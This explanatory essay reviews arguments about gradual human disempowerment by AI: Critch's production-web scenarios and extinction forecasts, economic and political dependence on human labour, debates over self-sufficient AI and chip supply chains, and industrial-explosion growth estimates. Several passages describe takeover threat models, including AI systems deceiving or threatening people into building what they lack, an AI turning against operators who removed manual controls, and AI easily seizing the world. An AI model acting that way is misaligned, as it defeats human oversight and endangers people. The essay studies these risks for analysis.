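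Nobody chooses a goal for the web as a whole. Each company's software has learned from past business practices that worked, so it pursues something like maximum production in its own industry, but people cannot work out its exact aims from the many numbers inside it. This hardly matters at first, because the companies sell excellent goods at very low prices. Their directors begin to wonder whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Regulators can't tell either, because the companies now pay each other in digital currencies and leave no useful paper trail. Taking them to court is also difficult, because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from the low prices.

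By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, they depend on the companies for their basic needs. In one version of the story, governments could shut the web down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The governments don't fight, and the companies gradually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

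Critch tells the story four times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, banks automate themselves. In the fastest version, automated businesses build so many free houses that house prices fall, then give homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from demanding regulation. All four versions end the same way because competition pushes in the same direction no matter who takes each step.

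He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave it. Similarly, shutting down one company would not stop the production web, because that company's competitors would take over its business.

The story assumes that companies quickly do whatever is most efficient. A reviewer of the post found this unconvincing, since big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to the changes. The AI-managed shop in San Francisco supports the reviewer's view for now, because competitors have no reason to copy a manager that loses money. Better AI could give them a reason. Slow companies would then delay the production web, which would help if people used the extra time to agree on limits.

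### Harm without a culprit

Critch developed the idea with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the large-scale harms AI could cause by who is accountable for them. Often someone is to blame, such as a criminal, a government at war or a company that knowingly ignores its product's side effects. But the paper also describes a "diffusion of responsibility", in which many people's systems combine to cause harm and nobody in particular is to blame.

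A real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage. Regulators traced the start of the crash to one very large automated sale, but that sale would not have caused a crash without other companies' programs. Regulators could fine Knight Capital for its failure two years later because the faulty router belonged to one company, but it is much harder to say whom they should have fined for the 2010 crash.

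Critch and Russell also give an invented example. Employers use an algorithm to predict whether a job applicant will be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some start stealing to get by. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more of these people, and the arrests reinforce the algorithm's predictions. The employers and the police can defend their decisions by citing the algorithm's record, but those decisions help make it accurate.

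The same reasoning has been applied to the "production web", a scenario in which companies adopt AI because it helps them, and competition makes them hand over more control to it. People in this scenario never agree on when to slow down. Once automated companies can buy from and sell to one another, they have no commercial reason to look after people.

At that point, people may still be able to stop the web. But Critch and Russell expect that even in the best case, a shutdown would bring decades of economic disruption and hardship, possibly including famine. A politician would have to ask voters to accept this to prevent a danger that some voters doubt. Waiting another year would usually look safer, but it would also make people more dependent on the companies.

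The oil and tobacco industries show how people can fail to stop a process they started. Governments have struggled to regulate both because the companies interfered with the regulators. Critch and Russell also give the example of ants that feed on acacia trees, eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, and then have to protect the trees to survive.

The tobacco example is partly encouraging, because many countries eventually restricted smoking, and far fewer of their people now smoke. Critch and Russell point out that regulators keep lead out of food, although nobody could notice the harm from a single meal. So people can deal with slow harms that have many causes. But people can still eat when lead in food is banned, whereas shutting down the production web would mean giving up the companies that supply the food.

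### People who would accept being replaced

In the 2021 story, people lose control because they don't understand what is happening until it is too late. *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) adds that some people would understand in time and let it happen anyway.

He divides industry into two parts. The machine economy consists of industries needed to build and maintain machines, such as mining and manufacturing. The human economy consists of industries that serve people but not machines, such as health care and education. In industrial dehumanization, the machine economy grows until it can sustain itself, while the human economy declines.

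Critch expects 1 to 10% of people to foresee AI replacing humanity within their lifetimes and accept it, an attitude he calls "successionism". They might have very different reasons. Some people think of AI systems as humanity's children, and others are angry about what humans have done to the environment. Someone who expects to die anyway might care more about getting rich first. These people could work together without discussing their reasons.

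Making AI obedient would not be enough to keep people safe, because the AI could be obeying people who don't mind if humanity dies out. How much this matters depends on how many such people there are and how much they control.

From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept causing human extinction for some other goal. This evidence is thin because it is his impression rather than a survey. AI developers may also differ from other people, and people may be more willing to say such things than to act on them.

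A small group could still matter if its wealth grew much faster than everyone else's. Suppose it owned 5% of the world's capital and automated everything, so that its capital grew by 30% a year while everyone else's grew by 5%. The group would own half of the world's capital after about 14 years, assuming that other owners didn't copy it and no government taxed or restrained it.

In the same post, Critch estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The table gives his figures, which are one person's forecast from October 2024.

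| Outcome | Critch's estimate | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction after people lose control of one of the first AGI systems | 35% | 28 percentage points become unavoidable by 2030, with everyone dead before 2040 |
| Extinction after people gradually give up control to AGI | A further 50% | 40 percentage points fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050 |
| Survival | 15% | |

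These figures imply that if humanity survived the first AGI systems, it would still have about a 77% chance (50/65) of dying out from the slower process. Few forecasts are this pessimistic, and Critch does not derive the numbers from a model others could check. They also include no probability of other disasters, such as someone deliberately releasing an engineered disease before either process has finished.

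Critch's other dates depend on AGI arriving soon. Critch gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2025 and an 80% chance of arriving before the end of 2029. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to AGI. Because Critch gave 2025 only a 20% chance, the fact that AGI didn't arrive that year is only weak evidence against the forecast. But anyone who now expects AGI later than Critch did should also expect the other dates to be later.

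Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman tell a new version of the story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They give it no probability and stress that such futures are avoidable. In this version, people befriend their robots, and by 2028 or 2029 they are debating whether robots deserve rights. In more and more places, robots become legal persons who can work for themselves, vote and run for office. Robots soon outnumber human customers and voters. Using farmland for solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve.

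The story explains how humans could lose control even if they start out owning all the machines. Its humanoid robots become common in 2027, which looks too early given how little such robots can do now.

### Why economies and states serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's work. They explain separately how this works in the economy, in government and in culture. Their argument does not depend on anyone wanting humans to be replaced.

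Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and workers receive about 60% of national income. An office worker can buy a coffee because she has wages to spend and because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, though none of them has to care whether she gets one. If machines did all the work, she would have no wages, and companies would have less reason to sell coffee.

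Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They pay for schools partly because educated people produce more, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from dictatorships into democracies. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse to shoot at a crowd. A government with automated police would not have to worry about officers refusing, and could use AI to detect a protest before it began.

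The argument about culture is harder to test. In the past, a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear, because their communities failed. If AI systems could spread beliefs and act on them, a belief might survive even if it destroyed the people who first held it.

People might hope to use one of these systems to correct another. For instance, a government could tax automated companies and pay everyone an income, so people could still buy things. But citizens who once funded the government would then depend on it, and the government could threaten to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues claim that such payments would make it even more important to keep control of the government, but not that the payments would be a mistake.

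People could get richer while having less and less say in what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They reserve "absolute disempowerment" for a world in which people struggle to meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment could hide the approach of absolute disempowerment, since comfortable people have little reason to demand an expensive change.

### States that live on oil

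Some governments already depend less on their citizens because they get most of their income from oil. They can avoid taxing people and use the oil money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. Binder argues that full automation could put every government in this position. Rulers would get their income from machines, and a machine army would reduce their need for human soldiers.

Oil states are a useful but imperfect comparison, because even they depend heavily on people. In late 1978, Iran's oil workers went on strike against the Shah. The following February, the army declared itself neutral, and the monarchy fell. If machines had pumped the oil and guarded the palace, neither the strike nor the army's declaration could have happened. Full automation could therefore be considerably worse for citizens than oil has been.

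However, oil does not always make governments ignore their people. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests citizens are more likely to keep their influence if they secure it before the wealth arrives. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so its example does not show whether citizens would keep their influence over a government that did not need them.

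Binder says that none of this is inevitable. The machines that could build weapons could also build houses and hospitals, and he expects the main obstacles to be political.

### Someone would say yes

A government that saw the danger might still hesitate to act alone. Binder gives the example of a US state that bans the robots, only for companies to build them in the state next door, which would collect the profits. If the whole United States banned them but China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to a ban, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology for as long as the ban lasted, and Binder concludes that some country would accept it.

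In a similar step in Critch's 2021 story, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to loosen theirs or lose influence. A government might therefore allow something it considers dangerous because it expects the danger to come anyway and would at least like a share of the money.

The argument is convincing about a permanent worldwide ban, especially if all countries can see when one succeeds, but less convincing about weaker limits. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to, partly because of treaties and pressure from other countries. The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria also gave up a long-term goal. These cases show that countries and scientists don't always build whatever they can, although neither case offered profits like those of an automated economy.

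Countries that want the robots might also agree on how to control them. A government can permit an automated factory and still require working manual controls and people trained to use them. These precautions would cost it much less than banning the factory. Binder's argument is a serious problem for such rules only if they slow a country down enough for its rivals to gain a decisive advantage.

### Wouldn't the owners object?

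Automated companies would still have owners, and a reader of Critch's 2021 post asked why the owners would put up with the production web. A company that did what its shareholders wanted could also automate everything and trade with other automated companies, but it is not obvious why it would then use its resources against its shareholders. Critch's story requires either companies whose aims differ from their owners' or owners who don't object. The 2021 version relies mainly on companies having different aims, and the 2024 version mainly on owners not objecting.

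*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar objection to Kulveit and colleagues. People would lose their wages, but all the income from machines would go to their human owners. Competition would not change this, because a person can let an AI system invest their money unsupervised and still own the money. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages heavily and give the proceeds to people. On this view, a few people would probably end up with enormous power, but humanity as a whole would not lose power.

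The companies that grow fastest in an automated economy may not be the ones in which many people own shares today. Owners may also understand very little of what their companies do. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* told a reader that the most important concern was legal rights for AI, where they expected existing protections to start failing. Critch and Tsimerman's story relies on such rights, because its robots earn money as legal persons, pledge it to charity and pay only small dividends to their original creators and supporters. But governments would have to grant these rights openly, so people would have a chance to oppose them.

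Voters, like owners, could object to a process, but even now a majority of citizens in a democracy cannot simply order a company to switch off a data centre. Companies have legal protections, and for good reason. Today's voters can also strike, refuse to pay taxes or change what they buy, but they would lose much of this leverage if nobody needed them as workers or customers.

As the objection about owners shows, a small group might keep full control of the machines, so "humanity loses control" may be the wrong description of the most likely outcome. Everyone else could still be almost as badly off, because they would depend on machines they could not correct or stop.

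### Obedient AI could warn its users

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that powerful people would let themselves lose power if they had honest and extremely capable AI advisers. A few dozen people might run the leading governments and AI companies. Their advisers could warn them that competition was about to ruin them all and help them reach an agreement. Because they would have to keep working with one another, anyone who cheated could expect the others to retaliate. The paper guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite obedient AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals.

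That figure comes from rough notes written after a couple of days of thinking about the paper, so the exact ratio means little. The reasoning behind it is stronger. The 2021 story becomes much less likely if people can ask an honest AI what the companies are doing.

People do not always want honest advice. A critic of the idea of gradual disempowerment tried to make the best case for it and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds of others turn it into products. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so companies have little reason to sell more truthful ones. People who profit from giving AI more freedom come to believe that doing so is right. A minority still consults honest AI, but everyone else takes its warnings as an insult.

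An obedient AI assistant can fail to warn its users if they have asked it not to upset them. It may also give a correct warning that is hard to act on. For example, an AI adviser could tell a government that it needs to reform the whole economy, but be unable to make rival parties or other countries agree to the reforms.

One reader of Critch's 2024 post thought that political support would not be the main problem. Most wealth and power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction, so the difficulty would be getting them to agree that it was coming and on what to do about it. Honest AI could help with both. Critch would presumably answer that the minority who don't object could gain power in the meantime. Another reader asked how people could protect industries that serve humans if they had no economic, political or military power left. Critch replied that he knew of no way,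 and that people must keep some power over machines to survive. He puts the chance of survival at 15%, largely because he thinks they probably won't keep it.

The gradual pace is a reason for some optimism. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people will understand the problem better once it begins, and they will have powerful AI to help solve it. This is plausible if the warning signs appear while stopping would still cause little disruption. But in Critch and Russell's story, the companies look beneficial until people can no longer do without them. Nobody has good evidence on whether clear signs of harm would appear before people come to depend on the machines.

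The critic also argues that handing decisions to AI is not necessarily bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI system that shared their goals might achieve them better. Delegating in this way fits Chin and colleagues' definition of control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. A patient who lets a good surgeon operate has not lost control in any worrying sense. But the patient can usually change surgeons or get a second opinion, and people would need a similar way to take decisions back from AI.

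### Faster dangers

Another reader of the 2024 post doubted that industrial dehumanization would have time to cause human extinction. An AI capable of running the whole economy could probably also design weapons, and someone might use them, deliberately or by accident, long before machines covered the farmland.

Critch replied that his two estimates don't overlap. The 35% includes cases in which people first lose control of an early AGI system and it then builds a machine economy that kills them. The further 50% covers only cases in which people keep control of the early systems. He agreed that if everyone died within the next ten years, a sudden loss of control would be the more likely cause. He expected the slower process to take until about 2050.

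If AI makes powerful weapons easier to build, people would risk a catastrophe from those weapons in every year of a long decline. Even a 3% chance each year would add up to about 46% over 20 years (1 − 0.97²⁰). This risk makes the decline less likely to run to its end.

The slow process could also make a sudden loss of control more likely. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* gave this as part of the reason for studying the slow process. An AI system that turned against its operators would have an easier task if people had already put AI in charge of the power stations. A company that had let its last human operators go would have nobody to run the plant by hand after switching the AI off.

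## Could machines sustain an economy without people?

For now, AI depends on people far more than people depend on AI. If every person died tonight, most AI systems would probably stop within days, because power stations would shut down and nobody would restart them. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines its title term as a population of AI systems that, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support it, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died.

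AI systems would need constant repairs just to keep running. To multiply, they could at first make their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Cotra expects these efficiency gains to run out, after which the systems would need new mines, chip factories and power plants. Eventually they would also have to cope with scarce materials, pollution from their own industry, and geomagnetic storms (disturbances from the Sun that can damage power grids).

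AI could have the skill to do all this and still fail because too few robots were in place when the people died. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that this might happen if companies had kept people in charge of building and maintaining power plants. She doubts that companies would wait long to give such work to AI. Once AI can do the work, she expects regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks to delay its adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years.

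### Machines that still need people

If AI killed everyone before it became self-sufficient, it would destroy itself too. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this mathematically with a population of humans and a population of AI systems. Shocks knock out some of the AI, and people restore it. If AI activity harms people, their numbers fall, and so does their capacity to restore AI after the next shock. The AI population then shrinks relative to the human one and does less harm, which keeps the humans from dying out. But if AI can restore itself and grow fast enough without help, harming people no longer shrinks the AI population. In the model, AI then grows without limit, and the human decline reinforces itself.

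The machines' dependence on people is less reassuring outside the model. An AI system might not understand how much it depends on people, or might cause a disaster that kills everyone before its own power fails. Dependence also protects only as many people as the machines need. If they needed ten million workers, that would be a reason to keep about one person in 800 alive.

Cotra adds that AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. They could deceive or threaten people into building whatever the systems lacked, perhaps in secret. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

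### From quartz to a working chip

Machines would have to take over many steps just to make a computer chip. The chip begins as quartz, a mineral made of silicon and oxygen. Furnaces heat the quartz with carbon to remove the oxygen, and chemical plants purify the silicon until less than about one atom in a billion is an impurity. Another plant melts the silicon in a crucible, draws out a single large crystal and slices it into wafers.

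The crucible also has to be made of very pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene flooded the town in September 2024, the mines stopped, and people had to restore the power and clear the roads.

In a chip factory, or fab, machines coat a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it, etch away part of the surface and repeat this for dozens of layers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites estimates by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that making chips can take more than 1,000 steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals. The Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that project the finest patterns. A fab with one of these machines would still need every other type of machine on the line, as well as service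 engineers, spare parts and continual adjustment.

The chip then needs memory, packaging, testing and assembly into a server. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments monitor these steps, because the supply chain is so narrow and technical that it would be hard to copy in secret. For the same reason, the chain would be hard for machines to rebuild. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. AI systems might develop one faster, but they could not count on finding an easier method soon.

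Finally, the server needs electricity. A gas-fired power station needs spare parts, regular turbine inspections, and fuel from wells and pipelines. It also needs transformers to put its power onto the grid. Workers still wind parts of large transformers by hand, and buyers can wait years for delivery.

Each of these products has its own supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, describes a metal that makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost, has no ore of its own and is refined almost entirely in one country. Gallium fits this description. It is mostly a by-product of making aluminium, so a machine economy that used gallium would probably need an aluminium industry too.

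### Critch's smallest set of industries

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch reuses his diagram of the production web, an imagined network of automated companies, and now describes it as the minimal set of industries needed to remove people from the economy, both as producers and as consumers. In 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he said only that the diagram showed most of the companies in the web. He lists the industries of the machine economy as mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The table compares them with the steps in making and running a chip.

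| Step | Work that people still do | Critch's industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mining and purifying quartz | Blast rock, repair diggers and crushers | Mining, materials |
| Making wafers and chemicals | Inspect and repair plants, deal with leaks | Materials |
| Running the fab | Install and service machines, adjust processes, trace faults | Manufacturing |
| Packaging chips and building servers | Fix machines, connect cables, fit awkward parts | Manufacturing |
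| Housing the servers | Build and wire data centres, replace failed parts | Real estate, construction |
| Supplying power | Inspect plants, repair lines, build transformers | Utilities, manufacturing |
| Moving goods | Load, drive and repair most vehicles | Freight |

Every step belongs to one of Critch's seven industries, partly because the industries are so broad. "Manufacturing" covers making both bolts and ASML's chipmaking machines. A commenter on the copy of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* posted to the forum LessWrong objected that weighing up whole industries is "a suspiciously high level of abstraction". In the production web story, robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, electricity and some 3D printers to get started, but a 3D printer cannot make the chips that control it. Critch's list is a reasonable guide to which industries machines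 would have to take over, but it is little help in judging how hard that would be.

A machine economy would be simpler than today's in some ways. It would need no food, clothes, hospitals or schools. It could also make older types of chip if the newest were too difficult, since self-sufficiency doesn't require the best chips. The older chips would be slower and use more electricity.

Proposals for industry in space face the same difficulty with precision parts. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that Mars plausibly has the main raw materials for a machine industry, and that the harder problems are robotics, reliable manufacturing and gradually making high-precision supply chains self-sufficient. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises a plan to build industry on the Moon in six generations over a few decades. The first generation would make gases,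 water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells. Only the sixth would make all its electronics locally.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years and possible within 5. Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Both forecasts are personal judgements.

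Cotra and Lee disagree less about AI's intelligence than their forecast dates suggest. According to Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, Cotra expects that by the early 2030s AI will outperform the best human experts at every task that can be done remotely on a computer, and thinks physical automation could follow within a year or two. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the mental abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but he doubts it would have enough bodies. If Cotra is right that the main weakness of today's humanoid robots is their software, better AI could make existing robots useful very quickly. Lee thinks their hands, balance and durability are also far from good enough.

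Lee expects that once a humanoid prototype can do what a person can, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion robots that are affordable and easy to repair. When Cotra asked whether he would trust the trend if production doubled every year, he agreed that costs and output become quite predictable once such growth has started. If factories made 10,000 suitable robots in the first year and doubled production each year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. For Cotra's date to hold, machines would then have to sustain an economy with roughly 10 million robots, or production would have to grow faster.

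Lee also worries about repair. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Today a factory can send a broken robot back to its maker, but in an economy without people, other robots would have to repair it. Suppose each robot works for seven days between failures, and each repair takes two days of robot work, including making the parts. Repairs would then take 29% of the robots' work. If each repair took eight days, the robots could never keep up, however many there were.

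Lee suggests that steel and plastic may never match some abilities of living tissue. Aircraft outperform birds in many ways, but nobody can build one that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Cotra replies that AI might skip humanoid robots and invent machines closer to living things. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks this could take decades.

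Much of the work that remains is also scattered across mines, forests and telephone poles. Clara Collier, the moderator, noted that companies have a strong reason to automate a chip factory but may have less reason to automate the suppliers of thousands of minor components. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots. Language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions around the same time because developers trained them on a broad range of text, and she expects physical skills to develop similarly. Such robots would remove the need to design a new machine for every odd job. Somebody would still have to pay for a robot at each remote site, even if it had little to do there.

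### What chip workers know

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the chip factories, because so much of what the workers know is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

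Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. She adds that AI might be intelligent enough to rediscover it by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and experimenting.

Lee questions how profitable automation would be, since an automated chip factory would save on wages but might not produce chips much faster. Collier and Cotra answer that the main gain would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, already can't easily meet AI companies' demand, and new factories in the United States struggle to find trained staff. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable. But if the scarce resource is expertise that Taiwanese engineers can't easily write down, robots that take over routine tasks won't provide it.

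Cotra's argument is more convincing than Lee's if AI learns alongside the engineers before replacing them. Lee's example is a sudden disappearance, but a company would normally automate one job at a time and keep the experts until the machines could work without them. The machines would still have to encounter enough rare faults during the years of transition to learn how to fix them.

Learning by trial is also slow when the trials are physical. In an earlier debate with Cotra, Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that AI can learn to handle unusual cases but will often have to learn by doing tasks inside real organisations, which limits its speed. An advanced chip takes about three months to pass through a fab. An AI system that changed one setting at a time and waited for the finished chips would learn from about four trials a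 year. Engineers can speed this up by testing partly finished wafers and trying many settings at once, and AI could do the same.

### How few people would be enough?

Machines could become nearly independent of people long before they were fully self-sufficient. Cotra suggests a weaker milestone, an AI population that a thousand people could sustain with unskilled physical work. The people would wear cameras and earpieces so that AI could tell them what to do, and they would not need to know how a chip factory works.

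Lee thinks a society run this way could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can. He doesn't think a thousand people would be enough, and his first estimate is tens of millions. If a thousand bodies were enough, he argues, the AI could use humanoids that break down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. Cotra asks whether thousands of people might be enough if there were millions of robots and people did only the tasks left over. Lee says no, because too many scattered tasks would still need a person on the spot, though he doesn't know whether that would require millions of people or hundreds of millions.

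He also hopes people would refuse to live like this. They might accept it more readily if it were a paid job. Some warehouse workers already hear through headsets which shelf to go to, and the clerks at Andon Market work for an AI manager.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a similar arrangement near the start of rapid industrial growth. People would help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots, while AI drew up the designs and managed the workers.

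The number of people AI depends on matters because workers can refuse. Cotra guesses that AI today needs tens of millions of people, and no AI system could secretly recruit or threaten them all. If AI needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough.

### Barely managing and doing better alone

In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra defines three milestones by what would happen to an industry's output if people stopped working in it. Farming has reached none of them, because without people tractors would stand idle and the harvest would fall to zero.

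An industry reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce anything, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would increase output. Chess has passed the point of supremacy, since a human partner only slows a strong chess program down.

Machines could reach adequacy in making AI without being fully self-sufficient. Suppose AI systems run on a million chips that each last ten years, so they need 100,000 replacements a year. If the machines could make only 20,000 a year without people, they would have reached adequacy, but the stock would shrink towards 200,000 chips. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between robot populations that can replace their losses but then level off and those that keep growing. Robots could sustain themselves long before they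 outnumbered people.

Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, fabs, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. She thinks AI research is already very close to adequacy and could reach parity a couple of years after getting there, then supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data. The production milestones would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Most of Lee's objections are about this installation and construction.

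AI production supremacy would come well after self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks people would by then be worse than useless at any physical task with a measurable outcome, from mining ore to launching a rocket. Every country would rely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. Keeping people in control would also reduce output, since by definition a company that kept human workers or supervisors in its fabs would produce less than one that had removed them.

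### What would change their minds?

Cotra would like graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoid robots factories are making. She also wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost. If software for general-purpose robots made no progress over the next few years, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer.

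Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He would take a rapid rise in cheap, reliable humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were clumsy, because people could redesign equipment with bigger knobs.

Lee and Cotra would interpret progress in specialised robots differently. If fixed arms and driverless trucks did a growing share of the work while humanoids stayed rare, Lee would conclude that people were still essential for the last few per cent. Cotra would count any automation of chip and power production as support for her forecast, though she accepts that the last few tasks may need humanoids or something more exotic. She wants researchers to map every step of AI production, count the people it depends on and track how that number changes.

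## How fast could an automated economy grow?

A company that wants to double its output today can buy more machines, but it also has to find more workers to run them, and people can't be manufactured. Binder gives this as the main reason rich economies reinvest so little. The United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces buildings and machines that have worn out.

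If robots could do all the work in mines, power plants and factories, they could build more factories, and those factories could build more robots. Researchers call the resulting acceleration in physical production an industrial explosion. Cotra expects robots to be capable of all this work much sooner than Lee does, but most estimates of the explosion's speed assume that full automation has already happened.

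### From directed workers to tiny machines

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI watches them through cameras, advises them and coordinates projects. This needs no new robots, so it could start early. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers would produce twice as much, that better management would triple output, and that the number of manual workers could double as AI took over office jobs. Multiplying these gives a 12-fold increase in output, which they round down to about 10-fold.

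That estimate looks optimistic. The threefold gain is based on the gap between top firms and average ones, and some of that gap presumably comes from better equipment, which an AI adviser can't supply. Twice as many workers would also need more machines or more shifts.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. No single robot has to be able to copy itself, as long as the factories together can produce everything they use. One factory might make motors, another bearings, and another the machines that make bearings. Many of the robots would be humanoid at first.

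The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at the atomic scale. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use the flies and rats as a guide because they have brains, and conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings. The comparison with animals is imperfect, because the fruit a fly eats already contains most of the molecules it needs, whereas a factory has to start with ore. This stage is far more speculative than the other two because nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind.

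Growth could also speed up during the second stage as robots became cheaper to make. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and ten times. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots would need one to five doublings, and that halving the cost would double the growth rate. Suppose the cost halves every three doublings, and the number of robots doubles every year at first. The first three doublings take three years, the next three a year and a half, the next three nine months, and so on. These periods never add up to more than six years, so mathematically the number of robots becomes infinite at the end of year six. Energy would run short long before then, and costs might stop falling too. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that growth would stay at its initial rate, but it can't be used to predict what would happen in the sixth year.

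### Two estimates of about a year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed of the second stage in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

One estimate compares the value of factories with the value they add each year. If a $1 billion factory adds $1 billion of value a year, all in the form of new factories and machines, it can produce the equivalent of itself in a year. In 2022, US manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value, which gives a doubling time of about two years (5.4 / 2.6).

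The note gives both amounts in billions, which must be a mistake. The US government's *Economic Report of the President* (2025) puts manufacturing's value added in 2022 at $2,684.5 billion. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces official data, puts the construction industry's fixed assets that year at about $458 billion, so manufacturing can't have had only $5.4 billion. The note's summary table also swaps the numerator and denominator.

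Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two years:

- Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and building them faster may cost more. They treat this as a small effect, because people have built very ambitious factories in less than a year.
- The calculation leaves out the cost of labour, which is very roughly half the cost of making physical capital. Robots would probably cost less, and the authors expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost.
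- AI could run the factories much better, which might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their earlier figures for better workers and better management would give a factor of six, but they consider that too aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly.

The last adjustment alone reduces the estimate from two years to between six months and one year, and the final estimate is roughly a year or less. The result therefore depends mainly on how much better AI would run a factory, which nobody has been able to measure.

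For the other estimate, they work out how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own replacement. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as much, and they double this again by assuming that AI makes it as productive as the best workers. The robot therefore earns $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in 100/240 of a year, or five months. (Binder's six weeks came mainly from assuming a $30,000 robot.)

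Five months is too short an estimate of the doubling time, because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. Owners might spread that cost over ten years. If the robots' earnings had to cover the cost of new factories within one year, this share would be ten times higher. Over two years, it would be five times higher, but each robot would have earned $480,000 by then, which is roughly enough. Building quickly is also expensive. A factory normally takes one to two years to build, and doubling in five months would mean building one in weeks.

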